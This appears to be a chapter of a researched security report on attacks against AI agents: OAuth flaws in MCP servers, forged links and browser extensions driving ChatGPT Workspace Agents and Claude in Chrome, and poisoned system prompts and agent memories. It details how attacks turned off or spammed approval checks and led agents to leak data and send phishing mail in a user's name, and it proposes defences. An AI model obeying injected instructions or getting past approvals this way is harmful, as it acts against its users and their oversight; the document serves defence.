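Dynamic client registration lets a program that has never contacted the authorization server register itself, state its return address, and receive an identifier it can use immediately. If the server accepts any address from anyone, an outsider can register a program with an address they control and persuade a user to follow a link to the real login page. If the user logs in and approves, the server sends the authorization code to the outsider. The only sign of trouble may be the return address, which many consent pages don't show.

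### How the researchers chose 119 servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well real servers handle these steps. The researchers collected 28,715 candidates from the search engines Shodan and FOFA and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of these, 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. In a random sample of 100 that responded, all but one were real MCP servers.

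Of the total, 40.55% had no login, 29% used a fixed token or key, and the remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The researchers focused on OAuth because it is the standard way to link a program to a user's account.

The study kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic client registration, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. It then removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that turned out to need no login, leaving 699. Of those, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, 50 didn't support registration after all, and 7 returned a login result without any action by the user. Excluding these left 119 servers.

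These 119 servers are not a random sample. All of them offered dynamic registration because the researchers selected for it, whereas 46% of the OAuth servers advertised it. A stranger could also log in to all 119. The study has no results for the 316 company servers, which may be better protected. FOFA and Shodan also miss servers on private networks and behind some firewalls.

The researchers connected to each server through the assistant in a code editor and recorded the traffic. Their detection program reconstructed each login from the first request to the token. It checked the recorded messages for missing safeguards, then sent altered requests to test whether the server accepted them. The researchers checked the consent pages themselves by looking at the screen. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have exposed a real user's data.

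The program raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. They found only one flaw that the program had missed, but a manual review can't rule out others. The confirmed total is approximate, since the published counts for individual flaws add up to 335.

### What was wrong with them

Each of the 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the study's four categories.

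| Category in the study | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | The server accepts return addresses or program identifiers without proper checks | 115 (96.6%) |
| Open client environments | The server omits safeguards for programs that can't keep a permanent secret | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server makes errors already familiar from other websites | 34 (28.6%) |
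| Delegated authorization | Protection fails when the MCP server logs in to a further service for the user | 18 (15.1%) |

Almost the whole first category consists of 114 servers on which an anonymous program could register any return address. Twelve servers accepted program identifiers that nobody had registered, which would let an outsider's program pass for a familiar one on the consent page.

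The second category arises because MCP clients often run on users' computers. A developer can't safely build a permanent secret into such a client, since anyone with a copy could extract it. Security then depends on PKCE and a clear consent page. But 81 servers let a client skip PKCE or use a weaker form, and 72 didn't show the user where the authorization code would be sent.

The most common mistake was a loose check of the return address, which Zhou and colleagues found on 28 servers. Fifteen of these would send the code to a different website, while the other 13 accepted smaller deviations, such as a page that didn't exist. Six servers let a program use the same code twice. Three either omitted the random value that protects against forged browser requests or used a predictable one.

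Delegated authorization involves a second login. A server that works with a user's online database, for example, must log in to the database company on the user's behalf. In 12 cases, the server required PKCE for the first login but omitted it from the second. In 7, it stored a return address inside the second login's data and didn't check whether someone had altered it. The 15.1% in the table understates this problem because it is a share of all 119 servers, and only 81 of them had a second login. Among those 81, the rate was 22%.

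These flaws matter most in combination. One server, which let AI tools edit documents and projects, accepted a substituted return address and didn't require PKCE. An outsider who persuaded a user to approve a login could have obtained that user's token, then used it to connect their own program and change the user's documents.

The finding that every server had a flaw is less surprising given earlier results for OAuth providers. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 test by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, in which 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP servers looked worse on PKCE. Zhou and colleagues could weaken or skip it on 68% of them, compared with 43% of the providers that supported it in the earlier test, although the two groups and methods differ.

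The flaws also vary widely in severity. A consent page that omits the return address doesn't expose anyone's account by itself, and open registration is harmful only if a user follows the outsider's link and approves the login. By the time of writing, the researchers had received nine CVE numbers for confirmed vulnerabilities. Seven were for unrestricted return addresses, and one was for the server that let users edit documents and projects. The ninth, unrelated to OAuth, was for a server with no login that exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

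### Replacing self-registration

A flaw shared by 114 of 119 servers is hard to blame on individual carelessness. A server that has to accept unfamiliar programs has little basis for deciding which return addresses are legitimate. Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting registration to approved address patterns, but this may exclude new programs that dynamic registration was meant to admit.

MCP's developers have chosen a different mechanism, the Client ID Metadata Document. A program's identifier is now a web address where its developer publishes a document with the program's details, which the authorization server fetches and checks. An outsider can no longer attach a new return address to a known program's identifier, because that would require changing a file on the developer's website. Anyone can still publish a document for their own program, so the consent page has to make clear which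 program is requesting access.

The mechanism also creates a risk, because the authorization server has to fetch an address that a stranger supplies. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious program could use this to make the server contact private systems.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated dynamic client registration, meaning that developers should stop adopting it. The feature still works for compatibility, with at least twelve months guaranteed between deprecation and removal. Until it is removed, many of the servers in the study can keep accepting self-registered programs.

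Self-registration also creates a confused deputy in some MCP servers that pass requests to an outside service. Such a server may use the same identity with that service for every program that calls it. If Mira has approved the server once, the outside service may record her consent and skip its consent page the next time. An outsider's newly registered program can then use the approval Mira gave for a different program, because the outside service checks only whether she approved the server. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the server to keep its own list of the programs each user has approved, and to show its own consent page before contacting the outside service.

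### A working model and the wrong party

All of these attacks can succeed while the model works as its developers intended. The ServiceNow agent carried out what the platform presented as an administrator's request. In JFrog's demonstration, Claude passed on a reply from the server it was supposed to use. An outsider with a stolen OAuth token doesn't need the victim's model, because they can connect a different one to the victim's tools.

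Better training on whose instructions to follow wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because the surrounding software determines which messages count as the user's. An impersonator on ServiceNow automatically gets the employee's authority. Treating tool output with suspicion wouldn't solve the oatpp-mcp problem, since a wrong package name isn't an instruction the model could refuse.

Software that searches messages for injected instructions has the same limitation. An administrator might well ask an agent to create an account, and the request would read the same if an impersonator had written it. The server therefore has to establish who sent the message before the text reaches the model.

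## Requests forged through a user's logged-in browser

A browser may attach a user's login marker, usually a small piece of stored data called a cookie, even to a request that another website triggered. In a cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker uses this behavior to make a logged-in user's browser do something the user didn't choose. For example, if an online shop relied on the cookie alone to verify requests, a malicious web page could change a logged-in customer's delivery address when the customer visited it.

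The outsider never learns the customer's password. They usually can't see the shop's reply either, because browsers stop one site from reading another's data. A classic forgery is therefore a single action, and the outsider has to know in advance exactly what request the shop expects.

Ordinarily, an attacker who forges a request through a user's browser must specify the action in advance and can't read the response. If the request instructs an agent, the attacker can describe a goal in ordinary language, and the model works out the steps, including those that depend on what it finds along the way. If the agent can send email, it can send the attacker the results. If it can change its own settings, one forged request can remove the checks on later ones.

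### Prompts carried in links

The simplest forgery of this kind needs only a link. Some chatbots accept links that contain a prompt, so that users can share questions. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that when a user clicked such a link, ChatGPT's website filled in the prompt and submitted it before the user pressed send. An attacker could use this to change how ChatGPT answered and to save the change in its memory, which carries over to later conversations. The attacker could also write a prompt that made ChatGPT summarize a web page containing hidden instructions, so that one click led to an indirect prompt injection.

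Unlike the forged request to the shop, this one comes from the correct website, because the link opens the real ChatGPT page and that page submits the prompt. A server that checks only which site sent the final request won't detect the forgery. It also has to check what led the browser to open the page.

Tenable reported the flaw to OpenAI on 15 April 2025. OpenAI had released a fix to all users by 30 April, but on 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. On 11 July, OpenAI replied that it had improved its handling of links and now used browser-supplied information about where a request came from to guard against automatic submission. Tenable lists this as the solution but records no retest, so the evidence that the second fix worked is OpenAI's statement.

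### AgentForger

Less than a year later, Zenity Labs, the research group of an agent-security company, found a similar weakness in Workspace Agents, a much more powerful part of ChatGPT. These agents can work in an employee's email, chat and document accounts, and can run on a schedule. To create one, an employee describes it to a builder chatbot, connects accounts, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

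Zenity Labs found that a link could supply the builder's first instruction, which the builder carried out as soon as the page loaded. In the researchers' test, one click made the builder create an agent, attach the accounts the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, turn off approvals for email and publish the agent. The builder also ran the agent in preview mode, which used the real accounts. The agent then ran every five minutes, followed new instructions in the researchers' emails and mailed back the results. The employee didn't have to click anything else or even open ChatGPT.

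The researchers called the flaw AgentForger. When they gave the agent further orders, it compiled a list of the company's people and projects, found a database password in a Slack message, and, under the employee's name, sent colleagues a link to a fake login page, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

The attack required an employee who was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one account. Connecting a new account would have opened an OAuth consent page, which might have made the employee suspicious. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) states that any organization using Workspace Agents with connected accounts was exposed. The software did leave all of them vulnerable, but an outsider still had to persuade an employee to click.

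Zenity Labs traces the attack to the design decisions to run a prompt from a link without asking the user and to let that prompt change the approval settings. By default, the agent had to ask before sending email, but the builder could turn this requirement off because its job was to configure agents for the user. A forged prompt could therefore disable the requirement and allow the agent to send email without the user's approval.

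OpenAI received the report on 4 June 2026, accepted it the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the feature that let a link supply the builder's instructions. Zenity disclosed AgentForger publicly on 23 July. Its announcement mentions no change to the builder's control over approvals, so an instruction that reached the builder by another route might still have been able to turn them off.

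There is no known abuse of AgentForger. Zenity describes about a dozen test scenarios and no real victims, but doesn't mention any search for agents that outsiders forged before the fix. Removing the link feature would not by itself have deleted such an agent, and a security team could easily overlook one because it acts under a real employee's identity.

### Three findings in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome (now called Claude in Chrome) is a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click links and fill in forms using the accounts a person is logged in to. Anthropic's website, claude.ai, could also send the extension messages to start practice tasks for new users. Three security companies found ways for outsiders to use this channel.

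Koi, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, reported the first flaw on 26 December 2025 and published it in March 2026. The extension accepted prompts from any address under claude.ai. One of these addresses hosted puzzles from another company, Arkose Labs, that tell people from bots. An outdated puzzle component still online there had a bug that let any website run code at that address. As soon as someone with the extension visited a hostile page, the page could give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them.

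Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On 15 January 2026, it changed the extension to accept messages only from the main claude.ai site, and Koi verified that its attack no longer worked. Arkose Labs fixed the old component on 19 February.

The stricter check verified which website a message came from, but not which program had sent it. Other browser extensions can add code to the pages a user visits, and a message from that code looks like a message from the page. LayerX, a browser-security company, reported on 27 April 2026 that an extension that had requested no special permissions could use this to control Claude. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed. In its tests, Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copied source code from a private repository and sent email.

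Claude was supposed to ask the user before taking sensitive actions. LayerX bypassed this safeguard by repeatedly sending approval messages, and concluded that the extension did not firmly tie an approval to a particular action. The researchers also changed the wording on web pages so that Claude misjudged what a button would do.

Anthropic replied on 28 April that it was already tracking the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. The 6 May update kept that part and added an approval step in the extension's side panel, where other extensions can't click. CyberScoop reports that the change made the flaw harder to exploit. LayerX could still control Claude when the user had chosen "Act without asking", a mode that skips approvals. LayerX also found a way to start a session with similar freedom for users who hadn't chosen that mode.

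Anthropic then stopped accepting arbitrary prompts from the page and limited outside requests to nine prewritten tasks. On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that another extension could start any of these tasks by faking a click on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or from code, but the Claude extension didn't check. The Hacker News, a security news site, examined version 1.0.80, updated on 7 July, and confirmed that the check was still missing.

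Three of the nine tasks opened the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026), one task looked for promotional messages in Gmail and clicked their unsubscribe links, so a forged click could make Claude act on the user's behalf as well as read their data. In the default mode at the time, "Ask before acting", the forged click only loaded the task, and the user had to approve it before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking", the task ran immediately.

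Manifold also found a setting that opened the side panel with permission checks turned off. In version 1.0.80, only the Claude extension could use this setting. LayerX had started a similar session from outside the extension in May, which suggests that Anthropic had since closed that route. Manifold was concerned that a later bug could reopen it.

Anthropic closed both of Manifold's reports. It considered the forged click part of the ClaudeBleed problem and said the report on that problem "remains open pending a complete fix". It classified the second finding as informational, because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. According to The Hacker News, however, Anthropic had marked the internal report covering the first problem as resolved before 9 June, and the code was still unchanged in July. As of 14 July, neither finding had a patch,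 an advisory from Anthropic or a CVE number.

### What may be asked and who is asking

Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the list of nine tasks changed which requests could be made, but not who could make them. A bank would have the same problem if it prevented the worst losses by stopping anonymous callers from moving money, but still told them an account's balance.

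Limiting requests is sufficient only if every permitted request would be harmless if a stranger sent it. Most of the practice tasks might meet that condition, but opening someone's mailbox doesn't. Opening a mailbox also exposes the model to text from outsiders, some of which may contain injected instructions.

Koi's finding illustrates a different weakness of checking the sender. The extension checked where messages came from but did not limit what an accepted sender could request. Once outsiders could run code at one accepted address, they could ask Claude for anything. Limiting requests would have reduced the damage in that case, while a reliable check on the sender would have stopped the forged clicks that Manifold reported.

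### A new default for approvals

On 26 August 2026, Anthropic made the extension generally available to paying customers and changed how approvals work. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) now reviews each action before Claude takes it. If the action seems safe and matches the user's request, Claude takes it without asking the user to approve it.

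Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* calls this mode "Automatically approve" and lists it as the default in the newer version of the side panel. Anthropic has introduced that version on several plans and is extending it to others. The old default, "Manually approve", is still available. For many users, the default therefore no longer includes the human approval that stood between Manifold's forged click and their email.

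It's unclear how well the classifier would replace that approval. If the software records a forged click as the user's own request, opening Gmail matches that request. The classifier also looks for dangerous actions, such as sending private data elsewhere, and might stop an attack at that point.

Anthropic's published tests measured attacks that hide instructions in web content. With all safeguards active, none of these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The tests did not cover forged requests, which arrive through the channel reserved for the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that the remaining risk "is not zero" and advises against using the extension for financial accounts or sensitive company data.

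It is also uncertain whether the forged click still works. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) wrote in September that Koi's flaw and ClaudeBleed were both closed, but gave no source and didn't mention Manifold's finding. The best evidence is still The Hacker News' examination of the code almost five months ago.

### An approval button within reach of the forger

The most recent case involves Dispatch, an Anthropic feature that lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, a program that can run commands on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, a November 2026 report for the endpoint-security company Forever Security, Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai. Another browser extension running on that site could therefore send commands to the computer.

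Claude hesitated when Weizman's test extension sent it a request to install an unfamiliar software package, but went ahead after the extension sent a reassuring message in the user's name. The approval requests appeared on the web page the extension controlled, so the extension approved them itself. The package only opened the Calculator app, but an attacker could have used the same access to steal files.

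The attack required the user to be logged in to both the website and the desktop program, with Dispatch switched on and the computer awake. The researchers reported no real attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). In May, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. In October, it told the researchers it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of that month. In early November, the researchers said the attack still worked, and Anthropic stated on its help page that some existing users could keep using the feature "for now".

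Weizman argues that a logged-in web session doesn't show that the user authorized a command on their computer. Weizman also says that two other Claude features allow the same attack, but the report includes no test of them.

### How serious the flaws are

Manifold rated the forged click 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking". Anthropic published no score of its own, but it closed the report as a duplicate and treated the related settings flaw as informational. Zenity called AgentForger critical. All the companies that found these flaws sell security products, so they benefit when a flaw sounds serious, while the companies responsible for the software benefit from the opposite.

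Much of the disagreement over Claude for Chrome is about the malicious extension that the later attacks require. Weizman acknowledges that such an extension is already a serious compromise, since it can read sensitive pages and act through a person's logged-in accounts. An extension with access to every website can read Gmail without Claude's help. The flaws matter most when an extension can run only on claude.ai, because it can then use Claude to reach email and documents it couldn't open itself.

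An extension that was legitimate when the user installed it could also enable the attack, through a compromised update or a security flaw of its own. Manifold's scores don't include the chance that a given user has a malicious or vulnerable extension. The flaws are better established than their severity, since Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the ones that Koi and Zenity reported, and The Hacker News independently found Manifold's in the code.

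### Remedies and their costs

Checking where a request came from is easy, because browsers already supply the information. OpenAI used this approach for linked prompts in 2025. It is less convenient for users, because a prompt from another website can no longer run automatically, even when a colleague shared it for good reason. An origin check also accepts requests from anything running on a trusted site, which is how both Koi and LayerX got past Anthropic's checks.

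To block forged requests, web developers often use a token, an unpredictable value that the server puts in its own page and requires with each request. Another website can't read the page, so it can't supply the value. Developers have to issue and check these tokens, and legitimate outside programs need a separate way to connect.

Page tokens would offer little protection against the attacks on models described here. In AgentForger, the real ChatGPT page submitted the prompt and could have attached a valid token. In ClaudeBleed, the hostile code ran inside the page, where it might have been able to read one. LayerX recommends signed requests between the page and the extension, but these would help only if other code on the page couldn't use the signing key. It also suggests accepting messages only from named extensions, which would stop claude.ai from starting tasks directly.

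Asking the user to confirm an action checks whether they intended it, and this can work even when the request comes from the correct page. The confirmation button has to be somewhere the forger can't click, and LayerX recommends that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once. The agent also must not be able to turn off the confirmation requirement. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings. OpenAI's agent builder lacked this protection when Zenity tested it.

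Confirmation requests constantly interrupt users. Borah warns that users who see too many switch to a permissive mode, which removes the protection completely. Automatic review interrupts users less, but according to Anthropic it uses more of a customer's usage allowance.

Confirmation can be much simpler for prompts in links, because the website can fill in the text and wait for the user to press send. This takes one click and would have stopped both ChatGPT attacks unless the user sent the prompt without reading it.

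## Stored instructions that outsiders can rewrite

A forged request does lasting damage when it changes data the system stores, as when a link altered ChatGPT's memory. An outsider who can write to that storage directly doesn't need a user's browser.

The wholesaler keeps its system prompt and purchase orders in files or a database, along with any notes the assistant has saved about how Mira likes to work. The model can't tell whether an outsider has changed this text. Anyone who can edit the stored text can therefore instruct the model on every later request that uses it.

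Operators keep prompts in this form because they are easy to edit, and an edit can change a model's behavior without retraining. In one harmless example, on 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the system prompts of two existing Claude models saying that Claude need not apologize to users who insult it (Willison, 2025).

### Why a stored instruction does more damage than a single message

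An injected user message affects the answer to that message or to similar ones. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) points out that an altered system prompt can affect every later conversation. It can also affect every user, because the application uses the same system prompt for all of them. A stored document affects anyone whose question retrieves it, while a saved memory usually affects one person's agent.

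Training a model to rank the system prompt highest helps it resist instructions in a supplier's email, but also makes it follow a rewritten system prompt more faithfully. If an outsider deletes the line that limits the wholesaler's payments to accounts on file, an email asking for payment to a new account no longer conflicts with any higher-ranked instruction.

Retrieved documents and memories should carry less authority, but the software that selects them often ignores where they came from. *The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that memory systems rank entries by similarity to the current request and never check whether they can be trusted, so a convincing planted entry can rank as highly as a real one.

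### How long planted memories last

An outsider can often write to an agent's memory without access to the database, because the agent itself adds the entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with the false claim that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent that saves this preference might leak every invoice from then on, whereas an agent without memory might leak only one.

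The researchers measured this with agents that worked through series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Each task began in a fresh session, and one of five memory systems carried information forward. The researchers inserted a hostile instruction only once, in a tool's output during the first session. When the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the instruction wasn't tailored to the memory system, the agent followed it in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system.

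Memory did not always make the attack more successful. With A-MEM, the instruction worked immediately in 25% of runs and in some later session in 46%. With Letta, the figures were 24% and 17%. Four of the five systems saved at least part of the text in about 98% of runs or more, so the attack rarely failed at that step. More often, the agents retrieved the instruction but didn't act on it. With those four systems, they carried it out in roughly a quarter of the later tasks where memory returned it.

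Planted text also spread to new entries. An agent that followed the planted instruction could save a record of having done so, which then served as a precedent. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where planted text came back, at least some of it came from entries written after the first session. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these later ones.

The effect is weaker when the memory already holds a lot of genuine material. In a test with mixed tasks and about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, the instruction influenced at most about 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta, but with the system Memora it took effect at least once in 45% of runs. All the tasks were simulated, though Yang and colleagues also cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

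### The Lilli disclosure

The best-known case of exposed system prompts involves Lilli, an internal assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 40,000 staff. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026 by the security startup CodeWall, describes how the company aimed an AI agent at Lilli without any login. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests), 22 of which didn't require authentication.

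One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches to a database and was open to SQL injection. Its developers had guarded against this in the search text but not in the names of the data fields. CodeWall says this gave its agent read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. Programmers have known about SQL injection since the 1990s, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. CodeWall says McKinsey's internal scanners had found no problems in more than two years.

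CodeWall reported that the accessible data included 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. It also reported that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with a single command.

CodeWall's agent found the flaw on 28 February, and CodeWall emailed McKinsey the next day. On 2 March, McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked access to the documentation. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), issued on 11 March, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had "identified no evidence" that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party accessed client data or confidential client information.

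### What CodeWall showed and what it inferred

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Lilli had a serious flaw | McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it |
| CodeWall's agent read production data | CodeWall's account |
| 46.5 million messages were within reach | CodeWall's count, with no explanation of how it arrived at the number |
| The agent could write to the database | CodeWall's account, which describes no change that the agent made |
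| An outsider could have rewritten the prompts | CodeWall's inference from the write access |
| Somebody did rewrite them | None |

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but its reported scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its figures could describe records its agent retrieved or totals the database returned. Kiledjian's main objection is that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between data an outsider could reach, data its agent opened and data its agent copied out. He also doubts the two-hour timeline, because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow.

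Michael D'Angelo, co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, reaches a similar view in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. He writes that the public record supports the general outline of the incident but doesn't independently prove every count or step. He attributes the initial access to ordinary web-security failure and says the AI system only widened the consequences.

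Much of the apparent conflict between the two companies disappears when reaching data is distinguished from opening it. CodeWall says its agent read individual employees' search histories, while McKinsey's denial covers client information. CodeWall's evidence for the 728,000 files it lists is file names and download addresses. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). CodeWall could therefore have had broad access to the database without opening a client document.

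CodeWall counted 95 "configs", a figure that covers both system prompts and model settings, and said separately that the prompts were in the writable database. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) goes further and refers to "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall's post supports the view that Lilli's prompts were writable, but CodeWall didn't say that all 95 items were prompts or that its agent tested write access to each one.

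No public evidence shows that anyone altered a prompt. CodeWall describes its testing as "verification-only". In *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, a review updated in September, Choda (2026) observes that "CodeWall does not say it altered any prompt". Choda also found no report of anyone else exploiting the flaw. McKinsey's statement covers client data but doesn't mention prompts. An intruder could have changed Lilli's instructions without opening any client data, so the forensic finding doesn't rule out such a change.

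CodeWall also wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since some databases record every change. Neither company has said what Lilli's database recorded.

CodeWall's post is hard to check partly because of how the company produced it. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter who identified himself as CodeWall's founder wrote that a language model had drafted most of the factual content from the agent's findings. The founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee. *Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database adds no independent support because its only listed report is CodeWall's post.

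Kiledjian also criticized CodeWall for publishing nine days after finding the flaw, which he considered too little time for McKinsey to complete a forensic review. Price told the news site The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post and agreed to the publication date. If so, CodeWall didn't rush McKinsey into disclosure, but nine days is still a short time to establish whether anyone else had used the flaw.

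### Posts that anyone could edit on Moltbook

Researchers did change stored text on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in late January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone on the internet could read and write the site's entire database. Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly independently found the same problem, which 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

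Moltbook used a hosted database service that lets web pages connect with a public key. This is safe only if the site's developers set rules for who may read or change each row, and Moltbook had none. The exposed data included 1.5 million tokens that an outsider could have used to post as any agent on the site.

Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January, and Moltbook's first fix, at 23:29 UTC, blocked access to the tables holding tokens and email addresses. An hour later, Wiz found that it could still write to the public tables, and it replaced the title and text of a live post with a test message. Moltbook blocked writing at 00:44. This also stopped Wiz from restoring the original post, and Moltbook deleted the test message a few hours later.

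The first fix dealt with leaked secrets, but the posts were meant to be public. A search for exposed private data would not have revealed that anyone could also change them. Developers have to test write permission separately from read permission.

Posts that outsiders can rewrite matter more on Moltbook than on an ordinary forum because agents read them. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that many of these agents run on OpenClaw, a framework that can have access to a user's files, passwords and online accounts. An outsider could have put instructions into popular posts under other agents' names.

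Roytburg's warning that "potentially millions" of agents might have acted on such instructions probably overstates the number. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz traced them to about 17,000 human owners and found that people could easily post as agents. Wiz refers to "thousands" of agents reading the site's content. It didn't test whether any agent would follow an altered post, and it reported no malicious edits. It did say the exposure raised questions about the integrity of everything on the site at the time.

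Closing the database did not block prompt injections sent through ordinary posts and messages. The security company Permiso found agents on Moltbook sending them to other agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. Some told other agents to delete their own accounts, and others promoted financial schemes. Write permissions could protect existing posts from tampering, but anyone could join the site and put hostile text in a new post.

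### Limiting who can change a prompt

A system prompt is easier to protect, because very few people need to edit it. Lilli's search function had to save searches but did not need access to the prompts. According to Choda, the injected commands ran with the application's database account, which could write to both. This made the search function a confused deputy. Choda recommends giving each service its own account and reserving write access to prompts for a separate one. With that separation, the SQL flaw would still have exposed data, but the outsider could not have used it to change Lilli's instructions.

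A company can also keep its prompts out of the working database. D'Angelo advises companies to look for prompts and retrieval rules stored as editable database rows rather than managed as controlled configuration. Programmers already keep source code under version control, which saves every past version and lets them restore an earlier one. If the wholesaler kept its system prompt under version control too and released it with the application's code, changing a row in the database would have no effect on the assistant.

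Version control also lets a second person review each change before it takes effect. A reviewer at the wholesaler would probably question an edit that removed the limit on payments. The reviewer needs a login that the person proposing the change can't use, or the check fails as ServiceNow's approvals did. Nobody should be able to bypass the review by editing the live prompt directly, and integrity checks and change logs can help reveal whether someone has. Staff who now fix a badly worded prompt in a minute would have to wait for approval.

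After an exposure, a company also needs to find out whether its assistant has been giving altered answers. Wharton recommends asking "Was any model behavior altered?" and whether earlier outputs need rechecking. Investigators can compare the live prompt with a trusted past version if they have one, although that wouldn't reveal an edit that an intruder had already reversed.

### Stores that have to accept outside text

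Human review is less practical for an agent's memory, which may gain entries after every session. Planted entries can also look harmless. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that they often read like valid facts or company policies, with no obvious command. It recommends narrow rules for what an agent may save, keeping outside content separate from what the user has said, and recording where each entry came from. In its tests of two agents, OpenClaw saved information more conservatively than Hermes, and attacks on OpenClaw succeeded much less often. Both agents used the same model, so the model is unlikely to explain the difference, but the result may not hold for other models.

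Recording the origin of a memory entry is hard because agents rewrite what they read. Louck (2026) describes an agent that reads a hostile web page and saves a summary in its own words, which then looks like the agent's own note. The paper, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes that separate software label each entry when the agent writes it, and that anything derived from an untrusted source also be marked untrusted. An untrusted entry could then determine a payment or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirmed the detail or the user approved that specific action.

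If Mira's assistant saved a supplier's new bank details from an email, it could remember them but couldn't pay that account based on that note alone. In Louck's own benchmark of eight leading models, no attack succeeded against this design, while up to 68% of attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded against existing defenses. The design depends on correct labels, so a trusted tool that an outsider has taken over remains a risk. The design also doesn't prevent a planted memory from biasing an answer. If the assistant told Mira that the supplier had changed banks, she might approve the payment herself.

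## Why injections leave little trace, and what records reveal them

When a planted email or a rewritten prompt steers an agent, the servers involved usually work normally, with no failed logins or crashes. An ordinary web log typically records the account or network address, the time, the function requested and whether the server answered, so nothing in it looks wrong.

Those entries help with a stolen password, because a thief often connects from an unfamiliar place, but they help much less with an injection, where the investigator needs to know what the model read. In its advice on monitoring AI systems, Microsoft describes a model's input as "assembled context" and recommends recording which pieces went into each run, where each came from and what level of trust the system assigns it. In separate guidance, Microsoft also recommends recording the identity behind the request, an identifier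 for the run, and every tool call with its inputs.

| Question | Ordinary web log | Record that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The account or address that connected | The user, the agent, and the identity each tool used |
| Which events belong together? | Times only | One identifier shared by every step of a run |
| What were the standing instructions? | Nothing | The version of the system prompt sent with that run |
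| What did the model read? | Nothing | The source of each piece of text |
| What did the model do? | Requests that reached the server | Each tool call, with its inputs and result |

The run identifier is easy to overlook. Without it, an investigator has to match a payment to an email by comparing times, and at a busy company several agents may be reading mail in the same minute.

### When the account is valid

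An agent usually works with its user's access rights, so an injection can lead to "unintended actions using the user's credentials" (Microsoft, 2025). Alerts for unusual behavior have a better chance of catching this than alerts for suspicious logins, but they are imprecise. In June, Microsoft (2026) released a playbook for investigating its Copilot assistants and Azure AI services. According to TechInformed, the playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour as worth checking, but warns that heavy users, automated work and testing can produce the same pattern. Such a threshold would also miss an injection that needs only one run.

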